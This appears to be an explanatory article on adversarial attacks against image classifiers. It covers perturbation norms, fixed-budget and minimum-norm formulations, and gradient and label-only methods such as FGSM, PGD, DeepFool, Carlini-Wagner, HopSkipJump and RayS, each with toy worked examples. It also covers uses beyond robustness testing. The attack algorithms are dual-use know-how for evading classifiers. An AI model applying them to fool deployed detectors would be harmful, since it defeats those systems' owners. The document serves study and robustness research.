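# How the choice of adversarial attack method changes results beyond robustness testing

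## What is an adversarial example, and what can each kind of attack see?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that has been altered just enough to change the model's output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a neural network that labels a photograph as a tiger cat, then labels it as a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. A person often cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers call the method for finding such a change an attack, even when nobody intends harm. The new output does not have to be a mistake. Brendel and colleagues call an input adversarial if it meets a chosen criterion, such as a changed label, even if the change would make sense to a person.

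*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial examples back to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam filters by changing a few words in each message. About a decade later, two groups independently began to compute such changes for neural networks. One wanted to evade spam and malware detectors, while the other, Szegedy and colleagues, wanted to see what an image network had learned. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label. They expected the change to show up in the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

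Attacks are best known today for robustness testing, which measures how easily small changes to an input change a model's output. Researchers also use them to infer whether a record was in a model's training data, to show that one model is a copy of another, to make a model forget data, to explain decisions and to detect tampering. Attacks differ in how much of the model they can access and in what they search for. Whether these differences matter outside robustness testing depends on which of the attack's results each use relies on.

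### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual setup for images. The input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel or colour value. The network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into class scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the highest score.

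For example, suppose a toy classifier labels images of two grey pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), as "bright" or "dark". The logit for bright is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5, and the logit for dark is always 0. For the image (0.7, 0.7), the bright logit is 1.4, which gives scores of 0.80 for bright and 0.20 for dark, so the predicted label is bright.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) defines it for any number of classes as the points where at least two classes tie for the highest score. In the toy case it is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.5, and the image (0.5, 0.5) lies on it. A real image may have thousands of values, so the boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions. Cao and colleagues point out that drawing random images and checking each one for a tie would be hopeless, because the boundary takes up so little of the space. Finding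 a point on or near it therefore requires a search.

### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the change added to the input, so that the altered input is x + δ. Its size depends on the choice of norm, a rule for turning a list of numbers into one length. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. (Some attacks use the L0 norm instead, which counts how many values changed.)

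The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of length 1 under both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity length of 0.1 but an L2 length of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm perfectly matches what people perceive as similar, and they use these norms largely because earlier work did.

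The boundary distance of an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its label. For a linear classifier with logit w·x + b, the L2 distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, which is 1.4 / 5 = 0.28 for the toy image. The shortest perturbation is (−0.168, −0.224), which darkens the second pixel more because the classifier gives that pixel more weight. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is 0.2 and the shortest perturbation is (−0.2, −0.2), which darkens both pixels equally.

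Deep networks have no such formula. The search problem is non-convex, so an attack can settle on a locally best solution even when a shorter perturbation exists elsewhere. The size of the perturbation it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The average-case margin is a separate quantity, the typical distance to a label change along random directions. In the toy example, darkening only the first pixel reaches the boundary after a change of 0.47, while brightening both pixels never reaches it.

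### Two problems that attacks solve

Both problems can be written with one function, called S in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). For an altered input, S is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. It is negative while the original label is unchanged, zero on the boundary and positive once the label has changed.

The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

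minimise ‖δ‖ subject to S(x + δ) > 0

The fixed-budget problem sets a maximum size ε in advance and asks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise S(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both, every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. The formulas swap the goal and the constraint. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, present them as two ways of settling one trade-off, since a more confident misclassification generally costs a larger perturbation. (Many attacks replace the difference of scores with another measure of error, without changing the structure of the problem.)

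On the toy image, a perfect minimum-norm attack under the L-infinity norm makes a change of length 0.2 and returns the image (0.5, 0.5), where the scores tie. The label flips just beyond that point. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.1 fails because it can only reach (0.6, 0.6), where the label is still bright. With ε = 0.3 it reaches (0.4, 0.4) and succeeds, with a score of 0.67 for dark. This image is well past the decision boundary, and the change has length 0.3 because that was the budget chosen beforehand. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that fixed-budget attacks tend to use all of ε, which puts their results on the outer surface of the permitted region.

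Researchers also score the two kinds of attack differently. For a fixed-budget attack, they report the success rate, which is the share of inputs whose label changes within ε. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step scale of colour values. For a minimum-norm attack, they report the mean or median length of the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues object that these figures do not allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack.

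Researchers have disagreed about whether an attack should look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error or the most confident error within a fixed perturbation budget. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that small perturbations suit the study of a model's sensitivity, but that a real attacker who could make larger changes would push for a confident error, and security tests should do the same. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, instead recommend minimum-norm attacks for testing robustness, because a single run gives the model's accuracy at every budget.

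The two positions differ less than they appear to. If an attack finds each input's true distance to the decision boundary, we can count how many inputs fall within any given ε, as long as the individual distances are reported and not just their average. But the distances don't show how confident the model becomes in the wrong label when the attacker uses the rest of the budget, which is what Biggio and Roli had in mind.

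A fixed-budget attack can also approximate a minimum-norm one if it is repeated with increasing budgets. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) starts with a small ε and doubles it until the label changes. If the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists within the budget, the resulting perturbation is at most twice the distance to the decision boundary. This bound doesn't apply when the first ε already succeeds.

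### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. In the targeted case, S becomes the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The two attacks are equivalent when there are two classes. With more classes, an untargeted minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, while a targeted one searches for the nearest point classified as the target, which cannot be closer and may be much further away.

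The choice of target class affects the measured distance. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Cao and colleagues prefer targeted attacks because they want points from many parts of the boundary, and an attack that always takes the shortest path across it may keep reaching the same few classes.

For an input that the model already misclassifies, the boundary distance depends on the measuring convention as well as the attack. Chen and colleagues measure from the model's own prediction, so the distance is still greater than zero. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) measures from the correct label and sets the distance to zero, since no perturbation is needed.

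### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient with respect to the input, a list of numbers showing how fast a score or error measure changes as each input value changes. Biggio and Roli describe the gradient as the direction in which the function varies most, and a white-box gradient attack changes the input along that direction. For the toy classifier's bright logit, the gradient is (3, 4), so changing the second pixel affects the logit more than changing the first.

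Black-box attacks don't use the model's internals. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and reads the class scores, and each submission is called a query. If the input is (0.7, 0.7), darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the bright score from 0.80 to 0.75, and darkening the second by 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.73. The attacker can estimate the gradient from these differences.

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, uses only the predicted label. All three of those queries return "bright", so the attacker learns only the sign of S and can't tell which pixel matters more. Labels are informative only near the boundary, where a small step can flip them, so decision-based attacks focus much of their effort there.

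In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and then applies the resulting perturbation to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation, though in some versions the attacker has already queried the target to train the surrogate. The method relies on an early finding by Szegedy and colleagues, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different portions of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

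Sources differ slightly in how they classify attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. Chen and colleagues class transfer attacks as decision-based attacks, whereas Brendel and colleagues treat them as a separate category. The separation is useful because a transfer attack can produce its perturbation without any labels from the target model.

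An attack's access to the model and the type of problem it solves are independent in principle, but they tend to go together in practice. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) observes that most decision-based attacks seek the smallest perturbation, which makes sense because an attacker who cannot see scores cannot maximise them directly. Comparing a fixed-budget gradient attack with a decision-based attack therefore usually changes both access and problem type, so either could explain a difference in results. A fairer test of access alone compares two minimum-norm attacks under the same norm, one using gradients and the other only labels.

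### What other uses take from an attack

Some uses of adversarial attacks need only the length of the perturbation, as an estimate of how far an input lies from the decision boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use this distance for membership inference, guessing that inputs far from the boundary were in the training data. Two attacks that find quite different perturbations can work equally well for this purpose if the lengths match, or even if the lengths only rank the inputs in the same order.

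Other uses take a point near the boundary. Cao and colleagues collect such points, record the labels that the owner's model gives them, and check whether a suspect model gives the same labels. How far the point lies past the boundary matters for this purpose, while the starting image and the length of the perturbation hardly do. Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks differ in how far past the boundary they place the point.

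Researchers who study which features a model relies on need the direction of a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), for instance, connects perturbations to patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easily disturbed. In the toy example, the shortest L2 and L-infinity perturbations have almost the same L2 length (0.280 and 0.283) but point about eight degrees apart. The L2 perturbation suggests that the second pixel matters more, while the L-infinity perturbation suggests that both matter equally. Choosing one over the other would barely affect a membership test, but it would change an explanation of which pixels the model relies on.

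The remaining uses involve training on a set of adversarial examples. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues make a model forget certain images by training it further on adversarial versions of them, labelled with the model's wrong predictions. The attack determines these labels, so a targeted and an untargeted attack could produce different training sets from the same images. The attack also affects which images are included. Their procedure increases the perturbation budget until every image to be forgotten has an adversarial version, whereas an attack that stopped at a fixed ε would leave out the images furthest from the decision boundary.

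## How does each kind of attack find its perturbation?

A gradient attack computes which way to move, while a decision-based attack has to infer it from labels. For example, suppose a classifier labels a point "positive" when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is above zero and "negative" when it is below zero. Unlike pixel values, the inputs here can be any numbers. At x = (2, 1), f equals 5, so the label is positive. The L2 distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2).

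The gradient of f is (3, 4) everywhere, so an attack that can compute it needs only one step to find this point. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, which is why the attacks below need most of their extra steps.

### FGSM and PGD: steps within a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. Let J be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, computed for the original label. FGSM returns the point

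x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

where ∇J(x) is the gradient of the loss and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). Almost every pixel therefore moves by the full budget ε, either up or down.

The formula solves the fixed-budget problem under the L-infinity norm, with the loss near x approximated as J(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, g·δ is greatest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g. This solution is exact for a two-class linear model. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across pixels. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the step moves the logit by εmn, while its L-infinity length stays at ε.

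In the example, raising the loss means lowering f. FGSM subtracts ε from both inputs, which lowers f to 5 − 7ε. The attack needs an ε of at least 5/7, or about 0.714, to reach the boundary. It fails with ε = 0.5 and lands on (1, 0), where f is −2, with ε = 1.

Repeating FGSM with a larger and larger budget ε doesn't always give the distance to the decision boundary, because the direction stays the same and the boundary may be curved. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets even a very large ε left some labels unchanged.

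Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which brings the point back if the step has left the permitted region. Under the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each value to within ε of where it started. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

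With ε = 1 and α = 0.3, PGD moves from (2, 1) to (1.7, 0.7), (1.4, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.1). The label changes on the third step, but the attack continues because it is maximising the loss. The fourth step would reach (0.8, −0.2), but the projection moves it back to (1, 0). FGSM found the same point in one step, as it always does when the classifier is linear.

On a network, the result depends on where PGD starts, so researchers usually run it from several random points in the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points per image. They found very similar final losses and conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will find a much higher one. But the end points were far apart, so two equally successful runs can return quite different perturbations of the same image.

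### DeepFool and FAB: steps to the nearest boundary

DeepFool addresses the minimum-norm problem, usually under the L2 norm. For two classes, each step replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the place where that approximation equals zero:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖₂²) · ∇f(xₜ)

DeepFool uses Newton's method for finding a zero, extended to many variables. Its steps often end on the boundary without crossing it, so it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. In the example, one step of (−0.6, −0.8) reaches the boundary at (1.4, 0.2), and the extra 2% moves the point across it to (1.388, 0.184), where f is −0.1.

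With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the closest boundary. An L-infinity version moves each input by |f| / ‖∇f‖₁. In the example this is 5/7, the same as the smallest budget that works for FGSM.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attribute this to DeepFool always moving toward the boundary point nearest its current position, which may not be the one nearest the original input.

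Their own attack, called FAB, adds a pull back towards the original. At each iteration it approximates the boundary by a flat surface, using the gradient at xₜ. It then finds two points on that surface: p, the closest to xₜ, and q, the closest to the original input x. The next position is a mixture of the two:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · p + a · q

To set the weight a, FAB divides the distance from xₜ to the surface by the sum of that distance and the distance from x to the surface, then applies an upper limit. When xₜ is already near the boundary, a is small and the attack stays close to xₜ, where the flat approximation is most reliable. (The full method also steps slightly past the surface, which helps to change the label sooner.)

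The pull matters when the search starts off to one side. FAB can restart from a random point whose distance from x is half the length of the best perturbation so far. Suppose it restarts from (1.6, 1.3), which is 0.5 away from x. A DeepFool step would stop at (1, 0.5), the boundary point nearest to the restart point, with a perturbation of length 1.118. If FAB limits a to 0.1, it moves to (1.04, 0.47) instead, which shortens the perturbation to 1.097, and later iterations shorten it further.

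Whenever the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards x and continues from there. At the end, it uses three queries to move its best result closer to the boundary along the line to x.

FAB has no step size to tune. Croce and Hein also prove that its result stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change any label. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't have this property. Scaling up the logits of a correctly classified input shrinks the gradient of the loss towards zero, so PGD may fail even though the decision boundary hasn't moved.

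### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty in place of a constraint

The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for the smallest perturbation, but it turns the requirement to change the label into a penalty. For a target class t, its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · P(x + δ)

where P(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ), with all logits taken at x′. When κ is 0, the penalty P is positive until the target class has the highest logit, and zero after that. The constant c sets how much weight the penalty has against the size of the perturbation.

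In the example, let the logit for "positive" be f and the logit for "negative", the target, be 0. If c is below 0.4, the best trade-off is a perturbation of length 2.5c, which stops short of the boundary. With c = 0.2, the attack ends at (1.7, 0.6), where the label is still positive. If c is 0.4 or more, the attack reaches the boundary at (1.4, 0.2).

For a network, nobody knows the right c in advance, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. They look for the smallest c that works, because with a large c the gradient steps follow whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest and do little to keep the perturbation small.

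The form of the penalty also matters. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Some penalties based on class scores are almost flat around a confidently classified image and very steep near the boundary, so a value of c large enough to start the search moving is far too large by the end. Penalties based on differences between logits change more evenly.

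Carlini and Wagner keep every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Real images allow only 256 levels per colour value, so Carlini and Wagner round the result. Rounding undoes some of the perturbations because they are so small, and the attack then repairs those images by changing one pixel at a time.

Raising κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ. In the example, κ = 1 gives the point (1.28, 0.04), at a distance of 1.2, if c is large enough. A minimum-norm attack can therefore end well past the boundary, which would otherwise require a fixed-budget attack.

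### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Decision-based attacks usually start from a point that already has a different label, however far it is from the original, and then reduce the distance. In the example, the attack could start from the origin, where f is −5 and the distance to (2, 1) is 2.236.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts an untargeted search by drawing images of random pixels until the model gives one a different label from the original's. A targeted search starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. Each iteration then has two parts:

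1. Take a random sideways step, staying at the same distance from the original.
2. If the label is still different, take a small step towards the original, and keep the new point only if it also has a different label.

Suppose the walk has reached the boundary at (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the original input. A sideways step of about ten degrees in one direction leads to (1.106, 0.329), where f is −0.37 and the label is still negative. The attack can then move towards the original input until it is 1.042 away. A sideways step of the same size in the other direction leads back to the positive side, so the attack rejects it.

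The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should keep the changed label. If the share is much lower, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way and stops when they have shrunk almost to zero.

This procedure needs only a yes-or-no test, so it works with criteria that have no gradient, such as whether the original class has dropped out of the model's top five. But it is inefficient, because every rejected step uses a query and provides no information about where to step next.

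### HopSkipJump: a gradient estimated from labels

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the rejected points as well. Let φ(x′) be +1 if the label of x′ meets the attack's goal and −1 if it doesn't. At a point xₜ on the boundary, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the model a small distance r away in each direction. It then computes

G(xₜ) = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + r·u_b) · u_b

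where the sum runs over b = 1 to B. Directions that lead to the adversarial side count as they are, and directions that lead back to the original side count in reverse. Their average approximates the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. This is also the direction of the gradient of S, the score difference that an attack tries to raise. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate lines up with the true gradient as r approaches zero.

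In practice xₜ lies slightly on the adversarial side, so more than half of the labels tend to be +1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average label φ̄ from each one:

G(xₜ) = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(xₜ + r·u_b) − φ̄) · u_b

The full attack repeats a short cycle:

1. Use binary search on the line between the current adversarial point and the original to find a point close to the boundary.
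2. Estimate the normal there. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so later estimates are more precise.
3. Step along the estimate, or along its sign under the L-infinity norm. In round t, the first step tried is the current distance to the original divided by √t. The attack halves the step until the new point is adversarial.

In the example, a binary search from the origin leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the original. Suppose the attack tries four directions, which happen to be left, right, up and down. Left and down give "negative", and right and up give "positive". The estimated direction is therefore (−0.5, −0.5), about eight degrees away from the true direction, (−0.6, −0.8). Stepping 1.118 along the estimate and searching back towards the original gives (1.15, 0.39), at distance 1.048. With a perfect estimate, the distance would be 1.027 after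 this round and 1.009 after the next.

Chen and colleagues first define their L2 method with the true gradient, then replace that gradient with the estimate. For two classes and a smooth enough S, they prove that the true-gradient version converges to a point where the perturbation is at right angles to the boundary. The nearest boundary point meets this condition, but other points can too, so HopSkipJump can end at one farther from the original image, especially in a targeted attack that starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Its solution can differ from DeepFool's because of errors in the estimate and because the two attacks approach the boundary from opposite sides.

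### GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA: using the shape of the boundary

The decision boundaries of deep networks tend to be fairly flat near ordinary images. *GeoDA*, by Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses this flatness. The attack estimates the boundary's normal from labels, much as HopSkipJump does, but then returns to the original image and searches outwards along the estimate until the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the estimate is perfect, this finds the nearest boundary point in one round. With the rough estimate from the four labels above, GeoDA reaches (1.286, 0.286), which is 1.010 from the original image. HopSkipJump used the same labels and reached a point 1.048 away.

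The boundary is never perfectly flat, so GeoDA repeats the process from each new boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues show that the best way to divide a limited number of queries is to increase the number by a constant factor each round, because a poor estimate does little harm early on, when there is still a lot of distance to remove.

SurFree spends no queries on estimating the normal. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree*, argue that trying more directions is a better use of a small budget. From a boundary point at distance d from the original, let u be the direction from the original to that point, and let v be a random direction at right angles to u. SurFree tests points of the form

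x + d · cos θ · (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

for different angles θ. These points lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the circle crosses it at the current point and again at the point nearest to the original, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. SurFree finds the second crossing by binary search over θ.

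The example has only one plane, so a single search from (1, 0.5) leads to (1.4, 0.2). With thousands of pixels, a random plane usually contains only a slightly better point, so SurFree has to search many planes.

*CGBA*, by Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, searches the same kind of semicircle but uses an estimate of the normal to choose the plane. An error in the estimate does less damage than in GeoDA, because the search can still find the best point in the plane when the boundary is flat. The semicircle also starts from a point that is already adversarial, whereas a straight search along the normal does not and can miss a narrow adversarial region.

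Targeted attacks tend to meet more sharply curved boundaries. For these attacks, Reza and colleagues propose a variant, CGBA-H, which tries smaller and smaller turns away from the current direction until it finds an adversarial point. It then searches in a straight line from that point back towards the original. They reject SurFree's argument against estimating the normal to the boundary, and CGBA produced smaller perturbations than SurFree in their tests.

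### Ray search: choosing a direction first

Another family of decision-based attacks treats the direction of the perturbation as the thing to optimise. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, define the function to minimise as

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ is adversarial

Here θ is a direction, and g(θ) is the distance along it to the boundary. The attacker can measure g by binary search, using only labels. This turns a yes-or-no answer into a number that changes gradually with the direction.

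An early method called OPT runs a binary search for every small change of direction, which takes many queries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, uses one query to find only whether the change makes g larger or smaller, by going the old distance in the new direction and checking the label. In the example, the direction from (2, 1) towards the origin has g = 1.118. Going the same distance in the direction (−0.8, −0.6) gives the label "negative", so the boundary must be closer that way. Sign-OPT combines many such comparisons, typically 200, to estimate the gradient of g.

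RayS is designed for the L-infinity norm and considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. It flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then of smaller and smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance to the boundary. The example has only four such directions, and the best is (−1, −1), which reaches the boundary at an L-infinity distance of 5/7.

FGSM uses the same direction and needs the same budget. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue on theoretical grounds that this match is general, because with enough queries, searches like RayS approach the signs of the true gradient. A close match can take an enormous number of queries, but a partial match is often enough to change the label. An attack that uses only labels can therefore produce much the same perturbation pattern as a one-step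 gradient attack, even though the two start from different problems.

RayS also measures g by binary search for each candidate. A later attack, ADBA, uses fewer queries by comparing two candidates directly, reducing the distance until only one of them still changes the label. Both attacks start from a direction with every entry set to +1, which Liu and colleagues consider a poor choice. They instead build the first direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, which requires no queries. Their attack also flips connected regions of this pattern instead of equal blocks, which may contain pixels that should move in opposite directions and whose effects then cancel out.

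Xu and colleagues keep the sign-based estimate in their method, ARS-OPT, but carry over momentum from earlier rounds and estimate the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. For an idealised version, they prove that the error in g falls in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which may not be true for a deep network.

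A second version, PARS-OPT, borrows from transfer attacks by computing gradients on one or more surrogate models and adding them to the random directions it tests. The target's labels still determine how far the attack follows each surrogate's gradient.

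## How do the perturbations differ in size, direction and pattern?

PGD usually ends well inside the region of another class, while DeepFool and HopSkipJump stop at the decision boundary. This difference comes from the attacks' objectives, but people often wrongly attribute it to whether an attack uses gradients or only predicted labels.

### Where the example ends up

The earlier classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, can be read as giving "positive" a logit of f(x) and "negative" a logit of 0. Starting from (2, 1), PGD with ε = 1 ends at (1, 0), where the score for "negative" is 0.88. DeepFool starts from the same point and ends at (1.388, 0.184), where the score is 0.52. HopSkipJump uses no gradients, but it also stops near the boundary, so the score there is close to 0.5.

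Real networks show the same pattern. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) measured the gap between the two highest logits for each adversarial example it had used to estimate boundary distances. Even the 99th percentile of these gaps was well below the threshold for flagging an ordinary input as too close to the boundary. *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (2021) used the Brendel-Bethge attack to produce low-confidence errors for its tests. This attack follows the boundary using gradients, so white-box access doesn't imply a confident wrong answer.

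| | Stops at the boundary | Goes past it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | DeepFool, FAB, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner with a large κ |
| Uses only labels | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, GeoDA | RayS, if the attacker moves the full ε along the direction it finds |

An attacker can also change the stopping point after the attack has finished. A binary search from PGD's result back towards the original image needs only the model's predicted labels. In the example, it moves the point from (1, 0) to (1.286, 0.286) and reduces the perturbation's L2 length from 1.414 to 1.010, which is 1% above the shortest possible. Doubling a HopSkipJump perturbation, by contrast, usually produces a more confident error. If PGD and HopSkipJump give different results in an application, shortening PGD's perturbations with this search is a quick check of whether the stopping point is responsible.

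Trimming doesn't turn PGD into a minimum-norm attack, though. PGD picks the direction that gives the highest loss at distance ε, and on a curved boundary this may not be the direction with the nearest crossing. (Without trimming, a PGD perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, however close the boundary is.)

### The shortest distance and the distance along a random direction

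Some methods don't search for a good direction. Blind Walk, which comes up later as a test for copied models, moves in random directions until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, we can calculate how the distance it measures relates to the shortest distance to the boundary.

Let f(x) = w·x + b be positive at the input x. The shortest path to the boundary has length m = f(x)/‖w‖₂ and points along n = −w/‖w‖₂, the normal. Now move a distance t along some other direction u of length 1. This changes f by t(w·u), which equals −t‖w‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and n. The label changes when f reaches zero, so

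t = m / cos θ

If θ is 90 degrees or more, the path never reaches the boundary. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction from (2, 1) towards the origin is 0.894, so the distance is 1/0.894 = 1.118, as found earlier.

In high dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the normal. With d dimensions, the cosine follows roughly a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 3,072 values of a small colour image, that is 0.018. Half of all directions face away from the boundary. Among the rest, the median cosine is 0.674/√3072 = 0.0122, an angle of 89.3 degrees, so the median distance is about 82m. (The average is infinite, because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.)

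If m is 0.2, 82m is about 16, which shifts a typical colour value by 0.3. Many pixels would leave the valid range before the label changed, so the result also depends on how the method treats invalid values.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*Robustness of classifiers*, 2016) extended this relationship to attacks that search for the best direction within a random subspace. For a flat boundary and a subspace of k dimensions, the shortest distance within it is about √(d/k) times m. Searching a random 1% of the dimensions therefore gives a perturbation only about ten times longer than the shortest one. This helps explain how a decision-based attack can make progress after trying a small share of the possible directions.

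In a linear model with two classes, the factor of 82 is the same for every input, so the shortest distance and the median random distance rank inputs in the same order. On a curved boundary, the factor can vary between inputs. Suppose that input A is at the centre of a spherical boundary of radius 1, while input B is 0.1 away from a flat boundary. The shortest distance is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, but the median distance along random directions that reach the boundary is 1 for A and 8.2 for B, so the order reverses.

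Even a slight bend in the boundary can matter because the path along a random direction is so long. Over a length of 82m, a boundary with a radius of curvature of 3,400m bends away from a flat surface by about m, the distance being measured. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of their result for curved boundaries, but for a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions it requires a radius of curvature of at least 15,000m.

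They also tested the √(d/k) rule on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each. The average distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. However, the smallest subspaces in this comparison had a hundredth of all dimensions, or about 31 for a small colour image, so these results don't show that the rule holds for single random directions. The ratios for individual images also varied more than the averages, with standard deviations of up to 0.34, so a method that compares individual inputs can't assume that the two distances carry the same information.

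### How the boundary bends near an image

The apparent shape of the boundary depends on which slice of the input space we look at. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows slices through the same network in which the boundary is strongly curved, almost flat, or so far away that it barely appears. Slices along two random directions typically show the distant boundary, as expected from the calculation above.

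*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For each image, the researchers used a gradient attack to find a short perturbation that changed the label. They then searched for another at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also drew random combinations of these directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each combination.

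The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. An image therefore has many very different perturbations of similar length, and an attack could return one at right angles to the shortest and still give a reasonable estimate of the boundary distance. (The measurements include only crossings at valid pixel values, which covered at least 40% of the sampled directions for ordinary networks, so they may leave out the most distant parts of the boundary.)

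Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature. At every point they examined, the boundary curved one way along some directions and the opposite way along others. It curved more within the subspaces their attack had found than within random ones. This fits earlier evidence, cited in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), that boundaries near data points are flat in almost all directions. The strong bends are concentrated in the few directions that attacks search for.

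### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, also changes how much the choice of attack matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network normally and then for 20 more rounds on DeepFool examples in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). The decision boundary moved further from the images and became flatter, and the curvature of the loss, measured across all 3,072 input dimensions, fell sharply.

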